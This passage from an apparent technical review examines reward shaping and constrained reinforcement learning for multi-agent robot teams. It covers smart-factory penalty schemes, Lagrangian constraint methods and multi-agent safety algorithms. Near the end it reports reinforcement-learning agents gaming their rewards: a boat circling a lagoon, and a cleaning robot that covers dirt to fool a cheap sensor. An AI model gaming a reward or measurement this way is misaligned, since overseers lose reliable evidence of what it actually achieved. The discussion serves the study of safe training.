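| Wrong machine | 0 | −0.2 |
| Average for a robot that cannot tell them apart | 0.13 | −0.07 |

Queueing would be worth trying on average without the queueing penalty, but with it, a robot that queues loses reward on average until it has learned to recognise the right machines, which it can learn only by queueing. Collision penalties discourage movement in a similar way, since all the robots start in the same place and soon need cells that hold only one robot. A robot that does nothing for the whole episode loses 5.0 in reward from the per-step deduction and incurs no other penalties. Early in training, this can look better than clumsy attempts to work.

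Once a robot can find the right machines, adding the penalty no longer prevents it from learning a working policy. The right machine still yields a reward of 0.8, and the penalty makes the wrong one clearly worse than before, so adding it at this stage corrects the policy the robot already has.

By the time the rewards change, the robots mostly repeat what they have learned, so they might not try alternatives. Ritz and colleagues therefore raised the exploration rate back to 0.25 after each change, so that a robot took a random action about a quarter of the time. They also reset the optimiser's momentum, because this running average of earlier updates reflected the old reward. They set the schedule by hand, like the weights, and believe that both the timing and the values matter a great deal.

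### A potential without an original reward

Ritz and colleagues describe their method as inspired by potential-based shaping, and the reward has a similar form. The one difference they name is that their shaping uses a discount factor of 1, while the learning algorithms mostly use 0.95. The shaping theorem requires the two to match. They consider the practical effect of the mismatch negligible and add that DQN with a deep network has no proven guarantee of finding an optimal policy anyway.

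A larger difference is that the method leaves out the original reward. The factory's reward consists only of potential differences, which is equivalent to shaping an original reward of 0 everywhere. All policies are equally good under that original reward, so the shaping theorem guarantees only that they remain equally good after shaping.

In practice, the robots do have an objective, because the potential at the end of an episode is not 0. Without discounting, the changes in potential telescope to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). All counts start at 0, so Φ(s₀) is 0 and the return equals the final potential, which is 0.4 for the robot in the worked episode under r5. The designer would get exactly the same rewards without potentials by giving 1.0 for each task and subtracting 0.4 for each collision as they occur. Phan and colleagues presented their version more simply, as the change in a score, and judged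 each episode by its final score.

The scheme is thus an ordinary sum of bonuses and penalties, so it can enforce a hard constraint, which a true shaping term cannot do. But for the same reason, the best policy depends on the weights, and poorly chosen weights can make the wrong behaviour optimal.

The emergency experiment raises a further problem. To preserve the guarantees of potential-based shaping, Ritz and colleagues report that they trained with a discount factor of 1 and moved the robots to a final state with a potential of 0 at the end of each episode. The extra move is why the step counts in this experiment go up to 51 instead of 50. If the reward for that move is also the change in potential, it takes back everything that the robot has earned or lost. The following returns are under r5:

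| Episode | Before the final move | Final move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked episode | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| The same, with three emergency violations | −2.6 | +2.6 | 0 |
| Doing nothing for 50 steps | −5.0 | +5.0 | 0 |

Every course of action earns the same total, so the correct action value in any state s is −Φ(s) for all six actions. A robot that learned these values exactly would have no reason to work, avoid collisions or freeze. Matching the discount factors at 0.95 would not help, because the discounted total would still be 0 for every policy.

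Yet Ritz and colleagues report that the robots trained with rx in this experiment finished their tasks and kept violations low. They don't explain how the robots could learn this from a reward under which all policies are equally good. The results show that training produced useful differences between actions, but they aren't evidence that the method keeps the guarantees of potential-based shaping while enforcing the rule to freeze, because the two aims are incompatible when the final potential is 0 and there is no original reward.

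In 2022, the same team published an extended version, *Specification Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Its abstract describes the method as embedding the requirements in the reward function, which is consistent with an ordinary reward. But the abstract mentions neither potentials nor the final state, so it does not resolve the conflict.

A designer who wants both enforcement and the theorem's protection can put the 5.0 for a complete item, the step cost and all the penalties in the original reward. The number of finished tasks can then serve as the potential, with a reset to 0 at the end. In the worked episode, the original reward is 5.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.4. The potential adds 1 after each of the four tasks and subtracts 4 at the end, so the total stays at 1.4. A robot that finishes only three tasks would receive 3 along the way and lose 3 at the end, so it would gain nothing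 overall from an incomplete item.

None of the seven schemes has this structure. It would give the robots early feedback, as r1 does, without changing the value of a partly finished item. The designer would still have to set the penalties correctly. With 5.0 at stake for each item, an emergency penalty of 1.0 would again be too small to stop a robot that is about to miss the deadline.

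## What the smart factory experiments measured and found

Ritz and colleagues tested their seven reward schemes in four experiments:

| Experiment | Robots | Algorithms | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single penalties | 4 | DQN | r1 against r2, r3 and r4, with r0 and r5 in an overview |
| All penalties together | 8 | DQN, VDN, QMIX | r1 against r5 |
| Penalties phased in | 8 | DQN, VDN, QMIX | r1 and r5 against rx |
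| Emergency signals | 6 | DQN | r5 against rx |

Each training run lasted 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, or up to 250,000 steps. For each condition, the researchers trained ten networks independently and reported the mean with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. VDN and QMIX used the same training settings as DQN.

### Measuring speed and compliance

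The measure of performance is "steps until solved", the step in which the last robot finishes its tasks. It depends on the slowest robot, so it tends to rise with team size even if no robot gets slower. Suppose each robot independently has a 90 per cent chance of finishing by step 35. Four robots will all have finished by then in 66 per cent of episodes, but eight robots in only 43 per cent. The measure is also capped at the time limit, so a team with one task left at the end scores the same as a team that never moved.

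The researchers measured compliance by adding up all robots' violations over each episode. This total counts every violation equally, although r5 penalises a collision four times as heavily as a path violation. A team that collided more often could still lower its total by staying on the paths. The researchers reported each type of violation separately for four robots, but only the total for eight.

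Ritz and colleagues call independent DQN their white-box test. Each robot has its own reward, so a robot that drives into a full cell receives the penalty itself at that step. In the black-box test, which uses VDN and QMIX, all robots share one team reward, so a penalty can't be traced to the robot that caused it, at least early in training.

The two tests differ in both reward and learning method, since VDN and QMIX learn differently from independent DQN. The study did not include a DQN team trained on the shared reward, which would have shown how much of the difference in results came from the reward alone.

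### Single penalties with four robots

In the first experiment, the researchers added one penalty at a time to r1, which rewards finished tasks and penalizes each step. They tried four sizes of each penalty, apparently 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, judging by the plot labels.

| Penalty | Effect on violations | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine use (r2) | A small penalty was enough | More steps, especially with large penalties |
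| Path violation (r3) | A small penalty was enough | None |
| Collision (r4) | Only larger penalties worked | Slower learning, but only with large penalties |

The plots' axes, which give a rough idea of scale, run to about 35 wrong queueings, 70 path violations and 20 collisions per episode for the whole team. The four robots together take at most 200 actions in an episode, so 70 path violations would be about a third of their actions.

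Ritz and colleagues don't explain why collisions needed a larger penalty, but the task suggests a reason. The paths are fixed, so a robot that tries to leave them at a given place fails every time and can soon learn not to. Whether it collides, however, depends on where another robot is going, and a small penalty leaves many risky moves worth making. In the previous section's choice between waiting one step and risking a collision, a penalty of 0.1 makes waiting better only if the chance of a collision is above 50 per cent. A penalty of 0.4 lowers this threshold to 20 per cent, and one of 0.8 to 11 per cent.

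The slowdown from the machine penalty also makes sense if the simulation applies the penalty for every use, as the reward formula implies. With a penalty of 0.8, a finished task brings a net reward of only 0.2, and a robot still looking for the right machine loses 0.8 for each wrong guess.

The overview compared these schemes with r0 and r5. Training converged under every scheme except r0, which rewards only complete items. Rewarding single tasks, as r1 does, was therefore enough to get learning started. Scheme r5, which combines the penalties, clearly reduced the total number of violations, and the team needed no more steps than under r1. The slowdown from the machine penalty did not appear, perhaps because r5 sets that penalty at 0.2, near the bottom of the range tested.

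If robots gained nothing by breaking the soft constraints, r1's reward for speed should eventually have eliminated the violations. Ritz and colleagues found that the robots learned some of these constraints easily as part of working fast, but that r1 did not remove all violations in the time available. For four robots, adding the penalties was therefore an improvement with little downside.

### All penalties with eight robots

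With eight robots, r5 again led to fewer violations than r1 under all three algorithms, but now every team took longer to finish. Ritz and colleagues suppose that robots in a crowded factory compete for machines and for stretches of path. Crowding could also explain why the same penalties now slowed the teams more, since each robot faces risky moves more often and should therefore wait more often under r5.

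VDN teams committed fewer violations than DQN teams under r1, but more under r5. This may be because a DQN robot under r1 loses no reward when it gets in a teammate's way, whereas a VDN robot shares the loss from the delay. Under r5, which penalises violations directly, DQN has the advantage because each robot receives exactly the penalties it caused.

QMIX teams committed the most violations under both rewards, even though QMIX can represent every team value that VDN can, and more. But QMIX also has to train a mixing network, with a hidden layer of 64 neurons, from the same 5,000 episodes. Ritz and colleagues report no separate tuning for QMIX, so the result may reflect these settings more than QMIX in general.

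### Penalties phased in during training

In the third experiment, rx reached the full r5 weights in two steps, after 2,000 and 3,000 episodes. By the end of training, the teams of eight compared as follows:

| | DQN | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations under rx | Nearly as few as under r5 | Nearly as few as under r5 | Nearly as few as under r5, but reached more slowly |
| Steps until solved under rx | Close to r1, well below r5 | More than r1, slightly below r5 | Between r1 and r5 |

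From episode 3,000 onwards, rx and r5 give identical rewards, so the same policies are optimal under both. Yet the DQN teams trained with rx worked much faster than those trained with r5 and committed almost as few violations. The r5 teams therefore did not need to work so slowly to keep violations low. They had settled on suboptimal policies, which fits the explanation that early penalties discourage robots from exploring.

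However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the weights. The researchers also raised the exploration rate again at each change, so the rx teams got two more periods of exploration than the r5 teams. Renewed exploration can help a team out of a poor routine even if its reward stays the same. The researchers could have controlled for this by resetting exploration for r5 at the same episodes, but they report no such run.

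Violations and steps jumped at episodes 2,000 and 3,000 before falling again. Exploration alone would produce such a jump. At the raised exploration rate of 0.25, eight robots take about 100 random actions in a 50-step episode, and many of these lead into full cells or off the paths.

The changes disrupted VDN, and the paper gives no specific cause. A likely cause is the way VDN divides up the team reward. Suppose the robots' values add up to an accurate estimate, and then one robot collides and the team receives a new penalty of 0.4. The sum is now 0.4 too high. Each robot's value counts equally in the sum, so the update lowers all eight values equally, including those of the seven robots that did not collide. In a DQN team, only the robot that collided receives the penalty.

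VDN can learn over many episodes which actions bring penalties, but the extra exploration makes this harder. Just after a change, at least one of the eight robots is acting at random in about 90 per cent of steps (1 − 0.75⁸), and any penalty it incurs affects all eight robots' estimates. QMIX, which also learns from a team reward, likewise lost much of the speed that DQN kept.

The replay memory may have made the problem worse. It holds up to 20,000 steps, or 400 full-length episodes. The researchers do not mention emptying it when the rewards changed. If they didn't, the networks kept learning from old rewards for hundreds of episodes. This would also affect DQN, so it can't by itself explain the difference between the algorithms.

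VDN might also have recovered with more time. The rx teams trained under the final weights for only 2,000 episodes, while the r5 teams did so for all 5,000. VDN might have done better if the reward had changed only after each team had recovered from the previous change, rather than at fixed points in training.

### Emergency signals with six robots

In the fourth experiment, the researchers added the emergency signal and trained six DQN robots under r5 and under the version of rx whose weights change once, at around episode 2,500.

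| | Emergency violations | Other violations | Finished within 50 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r5 | Prevented | Few | No |
| rx, after the change | Few | Few | Yes |

The r5 team's obedience is weak evidence that it had learned the rule, because a robot that never moves breaks no rules and obeys every signal to freeze. Steps until solved doesn't measure how much work a team completed, so the r5 robots may have finished nearly all their tasks or hardly any. A count of finished tasks would have settled this. The rx result is more informative because those robots were working and so had something to gain by ignoring the signal.

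Before the change, rx did not penalise robots for ignoring the signal. That is acceptable in a simulator, but nobody could train real robots this way for 2,500 episodes. A factory that kept training its robots after installation would need another way to enforce the rule in the meantime.

The experiment also doesn't show why r5 failed. With four robots and no signals, r5 teams had worked as fast as r1 teams. The fourth experiment simultaneously added two robots, the signals and the emergency penalty, and removed discounting. Ritz and colleagues cite its results as a sign that the mismatched discount factors in the other three experiments made little practical difference, but no two runs differ only in the discount factor, so the study doesn't test this. The success of rx is also hard to explain, because the final move to a state with zero potential should have made all policies equally good,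 as the previous section showed.

### Limits of the evidence

All the reported results come from one simulator and one layout. The researchers set the weights by hand and, in the third experiment, raised the penalties at the same points in training for all three algorithms. They do not state which penalties rose after 2,000 episodes and which after 3,000, so another group could not repeat that schedule exactly.

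The curves show violations during training, when robots still take some random actions. A robot in operation would normally stop taking these, so the counts may overstate how often a finished policy breaks the rules. But the counts come from the layout the robots trained in, so they could miss violations that would occur in an unfamiliar one.

An average over ten networks can also hide a bad one. If nine networks cause no collisions and the tenth causes 20 per episode, the mean is 2 and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 6.5. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, but a factory installs a single network, which could be the tenth. For a safety requirement, it would be useful to report the worst network's collision rate alongside the mean.

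The most important omission is that the study did not compare reward shaping with other methods. Ritz and colleagues expect that robots with restricted actions could still deadlock, but they did not train such a team to check. They also did not test constrained learning, which sets a limit on each type of violation instead of a fixed penalty, or a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. They note that two earlier methods for learning which actions to avoid had never been compared with reward shaping, but they did not make that comparison either.

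*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) describes methods that rely solely on reward shaping as ineffective in ensuring safety. The smart factory results are compatible with this view, because penalties made violations less frequent, but a lower average does not guarantee that a robot will freeze the next time the signal sounds.

The same group extended the study in *Specification Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which again used up to eight robots and the same three algorithms, and concluded that the agents could learn to satisfy a given set of requirements. According to *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2022), the main result was that agents learned to fulfil the whole specification when the requirements were introduced step by step in training,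 while naive approaches fulfilled only the functional or only the non-functional requirements.

That contrast matches the original emergency experiment, where robots trained with r5 obeyed the safety requirements but did not finish. It is overstated for the original experiment with four robots, where r5 reduced violations without reducing speed.

The 2022 process paper also suggests a second kind of gradual training, which starts with a few robots and adds more as the team learns. The original results support trying this, since four robots managed the factory without difficulty and eight did not. At that point the schedules were still made by hand, and the simulated factory had no physical counterpart yet.

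The first author's archived university page, *Dr. Fabian Ritz*, lists several master's theses on related subjects. Their titles refer to communication between agents in the smart factory (2020), compensation in potential-based shaping (2022) and a "specification aware" evolutionary search for errors (2024).

### Using training to revise the specification

Ritz and colleagues end by proposing that designers, who normally turn a specification into a reward, might also use the results of training to improve the specification. They suggest that if the agents do not need a requirement in their reward, it might not belong in the specification either.

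Training can show that a reward term is unnecessary, but the requirement behind it may still be needed. If robots stay on the paths just as reliably without the path penalty, a designer can drop the penalty and have one fewer weight to set. Dropping a term can even help, as with the machine charge, which slowed the robots down. But robots that avoid collisions only because each one wastes a step may stop avoiding them when the factory changes, for example if a new floor lets them push past each other, and if the designer has deleted the rule against colliding, nobody will be counting collisions.

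A requirement is logically redundant only if every policy that meets the other requirements also meets this one. An experiment tests only the few policies that training produces. Even if all ten networks in an experiment obeyed a rule without being penalised for breaking it, up to about 26 per cent of networks trained the same way could still break it, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The result can also depend on team size, so a rule about giving way might look superfluous with four robots but be essential with eight.

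None of the rules in the study passed even the weaker test. Small penalties reduced wrong queueing and path violations below their levels under r1, so both penalties had an effect. The path penalty comes closest to being redundant, but only in that it did not affect speed.

In their 2022 process paper, Ritz and colleagues recommend that developers keep the specification, the training target and the reward separate. The specification states the requirements in ordinary language, the training target turns them into measurable indicators, and the reward is whatever signal gets the agents to meet those indicators. Measuring the target separately from the reward lets developers detect reward hacking. They can also remove the path penalty from the reward and still count path violations in every test.

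Training runs may be more useful for finding conflicts between requirements. In the emergency experiment, the robots had to freeze on a signal and still finish within 50 steps. If no team could do both, the designer might decide to stop the clock during emergencies. But failure in training does not prove a conflict. A designer who had tried only r5 could have concluded that six robots cannot obey the signal and finish on time, but rx teams did both under the same final weights.

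## Setting the penalty weights, by hand and by constrained learning

Ritz and colleagues chose the smart factory's penalty weights by hand. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how much harder this becomes with each added requirement. Their agent moves through a small arena towards a goal. On the way, it has to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time, and keep its energy above a minimum level 99 per cent of the time.

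### Searching for weights by trial and error

The reward had the same form as the factory's, a main reward minus weighted penalties:

R′ = R − w₁ · [not looking] − w₂ · [in lava] − w₃ · [out of energy]

Each bracket is 1 on a step where the agent breaks its rule and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for 3 million steps for every combination of weights.

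| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that complied and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many of them, with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Almost any weight works for looking at the marker, because doing so hardly interferes with walking to the goal. The lava's weight is harder to set because the lava is in the agent's way. If the weight is too low, the agent walks through the lava, and if it is too high, the agent neglects the goal. The right value also depends on the other weights. The two pairs that worked were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1.

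Each additional requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, so a grid for five requirements would need 16,807. Designers can search more efficiently than with a full grid, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge reduces the burden. Some of the 343 agents might also have succeeded with more than 3 million steps of training. But a designer who guesses three weights and trains once is very unlikely to get an agent that meets the specification.

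### Limits instead of prices

A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer state limits and leaves the weights to the learning algorithm. It adds one or more cost functions to the usual reward, each with a limit d. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

In the factory, the return could count finished tasks and the cost could count collisions, with a limit of 0.5 collisions per episode.

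The standard way to solve this problem combines both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ is called the Lagrange multiplier and can't be negative. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy stays below the limit, the bracket is negative and the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that respect the limit.

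The algorithm approximates this contest by alternating between two steps. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the agent simply maximises J_R − λJ_C. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, and any standard algorithm can do it. With the policy fixed, the slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). Moving a small distance η down this slope, and never below zero, gives the update

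λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose the factory's collision penalty is 0.4, the limit is 0.5 collisions per episode and η is 0.1. If the robots average 2.5 collisions, the penalty rises to 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.6. If their average falls to 0.3 after more training with the new penalty, the penalty drops to 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58.

The penalty weight stops changing when the average cost equals the limit, or when the weight has fallen to zero and the agents stay within the limit without it. In the second case, the designer learns that the reward doesn't need the penalty term. If there are several requirements, each has its own multiplier, which is updated separately.

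### Stating a requirement as a rate

A limit is easier to choose than a weight only if the designer knows what the numbers mean. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn which costs were typical. Roy and colleagues avoid this step by using indicator costs, which are 1 on steps where the agent shows a given behaviour and 0 on all others. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so "stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01.

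Strictly, the constrained problem uses discounted totals. The discounted total of an indicator is its average rate times 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. This sum is about 10 for a long episode with γ = 0.9, so a limit of 1 per cent on the rate becomes a limit of 0.1 on the total. In practice, Roy and colleagues skip the conversion and average the indicator over recent steps. If the agent stood in lava on 30 of the last 2,000 steps, the rate is 1.5 per cent, and the multiplier rises because this is above the limit.

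The designer still has to choose the denominator of the violation rate. If the factory's emergency signal is active on 2 per cent of steps, limiting violations to 1 per cent of all steps would let the robots ignore the signal half the time it is active. The designer should limit violations as a share of the steps on which the signal is active.

### Agents that comply and do no work

A multiplier can also grow too large. If the agent takes a long time to learn to satisfy a constraint, the penalty keeps rising, and policy updates become so large that learning breaks down. Roy and colleagues provoked this by forbidding an agent to touch the ground for 7.5 million steps, then replacing this impossible rule with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's performance collapsed.

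Normalised multipliers prevent this by making all the weights add up to 1. The algorithm adjusts a number z for each of the K constraints and computes

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + ⋯ + exp(z_K))

where a₀ is a fixed number. The main reward gets whatever weight remains. One constraint can still dominate, but the updates stay bounded, and in the test with the impossible rule learning remained stable.

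The price is that many unsatisfied constraints leave little weight for the task. If a₀ is 0 and five constraints all have z = 2, the main reward has a weight of only 0.026. Roy and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained an agent for 10 million steps under five limits:

| Behaviour | Largest share of time allowed |
|---|---|
| Looking away from the marker | 10% |
| Being off the ground | 40% |
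| Standing in lava | 1% |
| Exceeding the speed limit | 1% |
| Having too little energy | 1% |

The agent had coped with each limit when it was imposed alone. With all five imposed together, it learned to comply but failed completely to reach the goal, much like the six factory robots that obeyed every signal and did not finish. It had settled on a trivial routine that it could hardly leave without breaking some limit.

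The solution was to make success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99 per cent of episodes. An agent that obeys the other limits but does nothing now violates this constraint, so the multiplier for success rises until moving is worthwhile. By the end of training, the agent satisfied all the limits and reached the goal.

However, success is a sparse signal, whereas the main reward also rewards progress towards the goal. Roy and colleagues therefore weight the main reward by the larger of its own weight and the success multiplier, and call this a bootstrap constraint. In the example with z = 2 for every constraint, now six of them, the weight on the main reward rises from 0.022 to 0.163. With this change, the agent learned much faster to reach the goal. The method also worked in a far larger world with hills and buildings, with four limits on behaviour and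 50 million training steps.

Constrained learning still requires some tuning. The learning rate for the multipliers was 0.03 in the arena and 0.00005 in the larger world, a 600-fold difference. Roy (2024) later concluded in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no universal solution exists and that designers have to pick the right tools for each application.

### What a fixed weight cannot do

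Even a perfect search over penalty weights can miss the best policy. Suppose only two policies are available, and the limit on expected cost is 1. Policy A returns 10 at a cost of 2, and policy B returns 4 at a cost of 0. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin before each episode has an expected return of 7 and an expected cost of 1, and no other mixture does better within the limit.

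| Penalty per unit of cost | Score of A | Score of B | Score of the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The agent prefers A when the penalty is below 3 and B when it is above 3. At exactly 3, every mixture scores the same, including A alone, so the agent has no reason to pick the mixture that meets the limit.

Constrained learning does find the right penalty weight. At λ = 3, the Lagrangian is 10 − 3 × (2 − 1) = 7 for A and 4 − 3 × (0 − 1) = 7 for B, which matches the return of the best mixture. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the two values agree for general classes of policies. But matching the value does not produce the mixture itself. With η = 0.2 and a multiplier of 2.9, the agent learns A, which exceeds the limit and raises the multiplier to 3.1. The agent then learns B, which stays under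 the limit and lowers the multiplier back to 2.9. Averaged over training, the agent's behavior matches the best mixture, but the policy that the designer saves at the end is either A or B.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example that no weighted sum of rewards can solve. Its remedy is to let the agent observe the multipliers and to keep updating them while the agent operates. In the example above, the agent would keep alternating between A and B, and its average cost would stay at the limit. This method requires the operator to keep measuring costs after training.

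Teams face a further difficulty because agents that act separately can't easily base their choices on the same coin toss. Suppose two robots each choose plan A or B, with the same returns and costs as before if they match, and no return or cost if they differ. If each tosses its own fair coin, they both pick A a quarter of the time and both pick B a quarter of the time, for an expected return of 3.5. Their best independent strategy is for each to pick A about 71 per cent of the time, which gives an expected return of about 5.3 with the expected cost at its limit. A shared random signal would restore the expected return to 7.

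*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the Lagrangian also gives the right value for teams, but the proof assumes a convex set of policies, which roughly means that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, caution that when agents choose their actions separately, the best policy under the best penalty weight can still differ from the constrained optimum.

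### Constrained learning in teams

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the two algorithms that most later work uses for comparison. All agents share a reward, and each has its own costs and limits.

In MACPO, the agents update their policies one at a time in random order. Each agent accounts for the updates already made, stays close to its previous policy, and accepts only changes that keep its estimated costs within the limits. Gu and colleagues prove that an exact version of this procedure never lowers the return and respects every limit at every iteration. The neural network version uses approximations, and when an update breaks a limit, the agent takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

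MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler than MACPO and adds Lagrange multipliers to MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO. Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots in which several agents controlled different joints. Both soon reduced safety costs to almost zero, while algorithms without constraints kept violating the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than the best unconstrained algorithm.

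Both have done less well in later tests. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams for battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, with a limit on lost units. Their method, CA-MAMBA, learns a simulator of the game from recorded play and trains the agents mostly inside it. The whole team shares a single multiplier, which the algorithm sets from the number of units lost in real battles, because the learned simulator underestimated that number in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings they detail.

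After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had lower costs than both older methods in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to catch up. At 100,000 steps, however, no method met a limit of zero losses, and CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 looser limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of those 12 after 5 million steps.

Shmueli and Shperberg also compared the learned multiplier with fixed weights, in a battle of eight units against eight with a limit of zero. The cost counts lost units, plus the survivors if any enemies remain at the end:

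| Weight on cost | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Learned, 0.54 at the end | 2.05 | 95% |

At a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat, won nothing and incurred the maximum cost. The learned multiplier avoided this failure but did no better than a fixed weight of 1. A weight of 1 was an obvious first guess because the algorithm rescales reward and cost so that 1 makes them equally important. Guessing was much harder in the arena, where Roy and colleagues had no such rescaling and had several requirements to balance.

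### Who pays for a shared violation

Gu and colleagues assume that each cost belongs to one agent, as a collision belongs to the robot that caused it. But many costs can't be assigned to a single agent. Suppose three robots are carrying a long load that is about to hit a pillar. One robot has to push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty, they all have a reason to change course, and the load may stop moving.

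Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, divide the penalty by influence. At each step, their algorithm measures how much the violation has grown beyond its previous worst level in the episode. It then works back through the simulator's equations to find how strongly each robot's action affects the safety margin over the whole episode. If robot i's influence is zᵢ and the violation has grown by Δc, its cost among N robots is

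cᵢ = N · Δc · zᵢ / (z₁ + ⋯ + z_N)

Suppose the violation grows by 0.3 and the robots' influences are 4, 1 and 1. Their costs are then 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15. The average is still 0.3, so the division changes each robot's share but not the team's total, and the multiplier still follows the team's cost.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on three agents that push a package around one obstacle, with six training runs per method:

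| Share of episodes | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian touched the obstacle less often than unconstrained MAPPO, but it reached the goal so much less often that its rate of reaching the goal without touching the obstacle was also lower. SafeDiSTL did far better, though its rate fell to 3.5 per cent with three obstacles. In a traffic task where agents control the flow of cars into a city centre, all three constrained methods kept congestion low. SafeDiSTL retained 71 per cent of the unconstrained traffic flow, compared with 48 per cent for MACPO and 43 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

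This comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing blame, because SafeDiSTL also measures violations differently. The older methods count a violation at every step, while SafeDiSTL counts only a new worst violation. After one bad collision, further collisions of the same depth in that episode add nothing to the total. That suits tasks where any contact means failure, but it would be less suitable for a factory that counts every collision. The method also needs either a differentiable simulator or many extra simulation runs to estimate the same influences.

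### Limits on the average

A constraint of this kind limits an expected value. If the limit is one collision per episode, 99 episodes without collisions and one with 100 meet it, because the average is one. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) considers such limits suitable for wear or battery use, but not for events that should never happen. For those events, it sets the limit to zero and counts the episodes without a single violation.

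When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier can only rise, because costs are never negative and their average can't fall below the limit. A low starting value then tends to permit violations for a long time, while a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious. At each update, Wagner and colleagues' own method requires a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, 75 per cent in the main tests, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. The following results are for a simulated car that drives to a series of goals among hazards, with the reward counted as 0 for any episode with a violation.

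| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.23 |
| CPO, the single-agent forerunner of MACPO | 82% | −0.73 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 |

Even with a limit of zero, every method in the table broke the rule in at least 18 per cent of episodes. Raising the limit to 15 made the other methods less safe on the easier tasks without much gain in reward.

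Agents also break the rules while they learn, since the multiplier rises only after violations have occurred. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, accept this deliberately. Their agents predict danger and, when the risk is high, post their position and intentions on a shared board for the others to read. In tasks where agents jointly move a robot under a speed limit, the average results were:

| | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
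|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at any test during training | 79 | 2 | 231 |
| Cost at the end | 6.9 | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Best return within the limit | 738 | 1,593 | 1,709 |

Co2PO's return was about 7 per cent higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its peak cost was more than a hundred times higher. That trade-off may be acceptable in a simulator, but it would not be on a factory floor. Patel and Truong report that in a second group of tasks, where agents navigate among hazards, no method met the cost limit by the end of training. A robot that must obey a rule from its first day needs something that checks its actions as it moves, such as a shield.

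### A constraint cannot repair a wrong reward

Constraints restrict how an agent maximises its reward, but if the reward is wrong, the agent still maximises the wrong thing within those limits. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward. For example, with a limit on collisions, the CoastRunners boat would still have learned to circle the lagoon, but without hitting other boats.

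In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tried to fix a wrong reward by adding a cost. A robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt earns as much as cleaning it and takes less work. A DQN agent trained on this reward covered two patches and delivered none to the bin.

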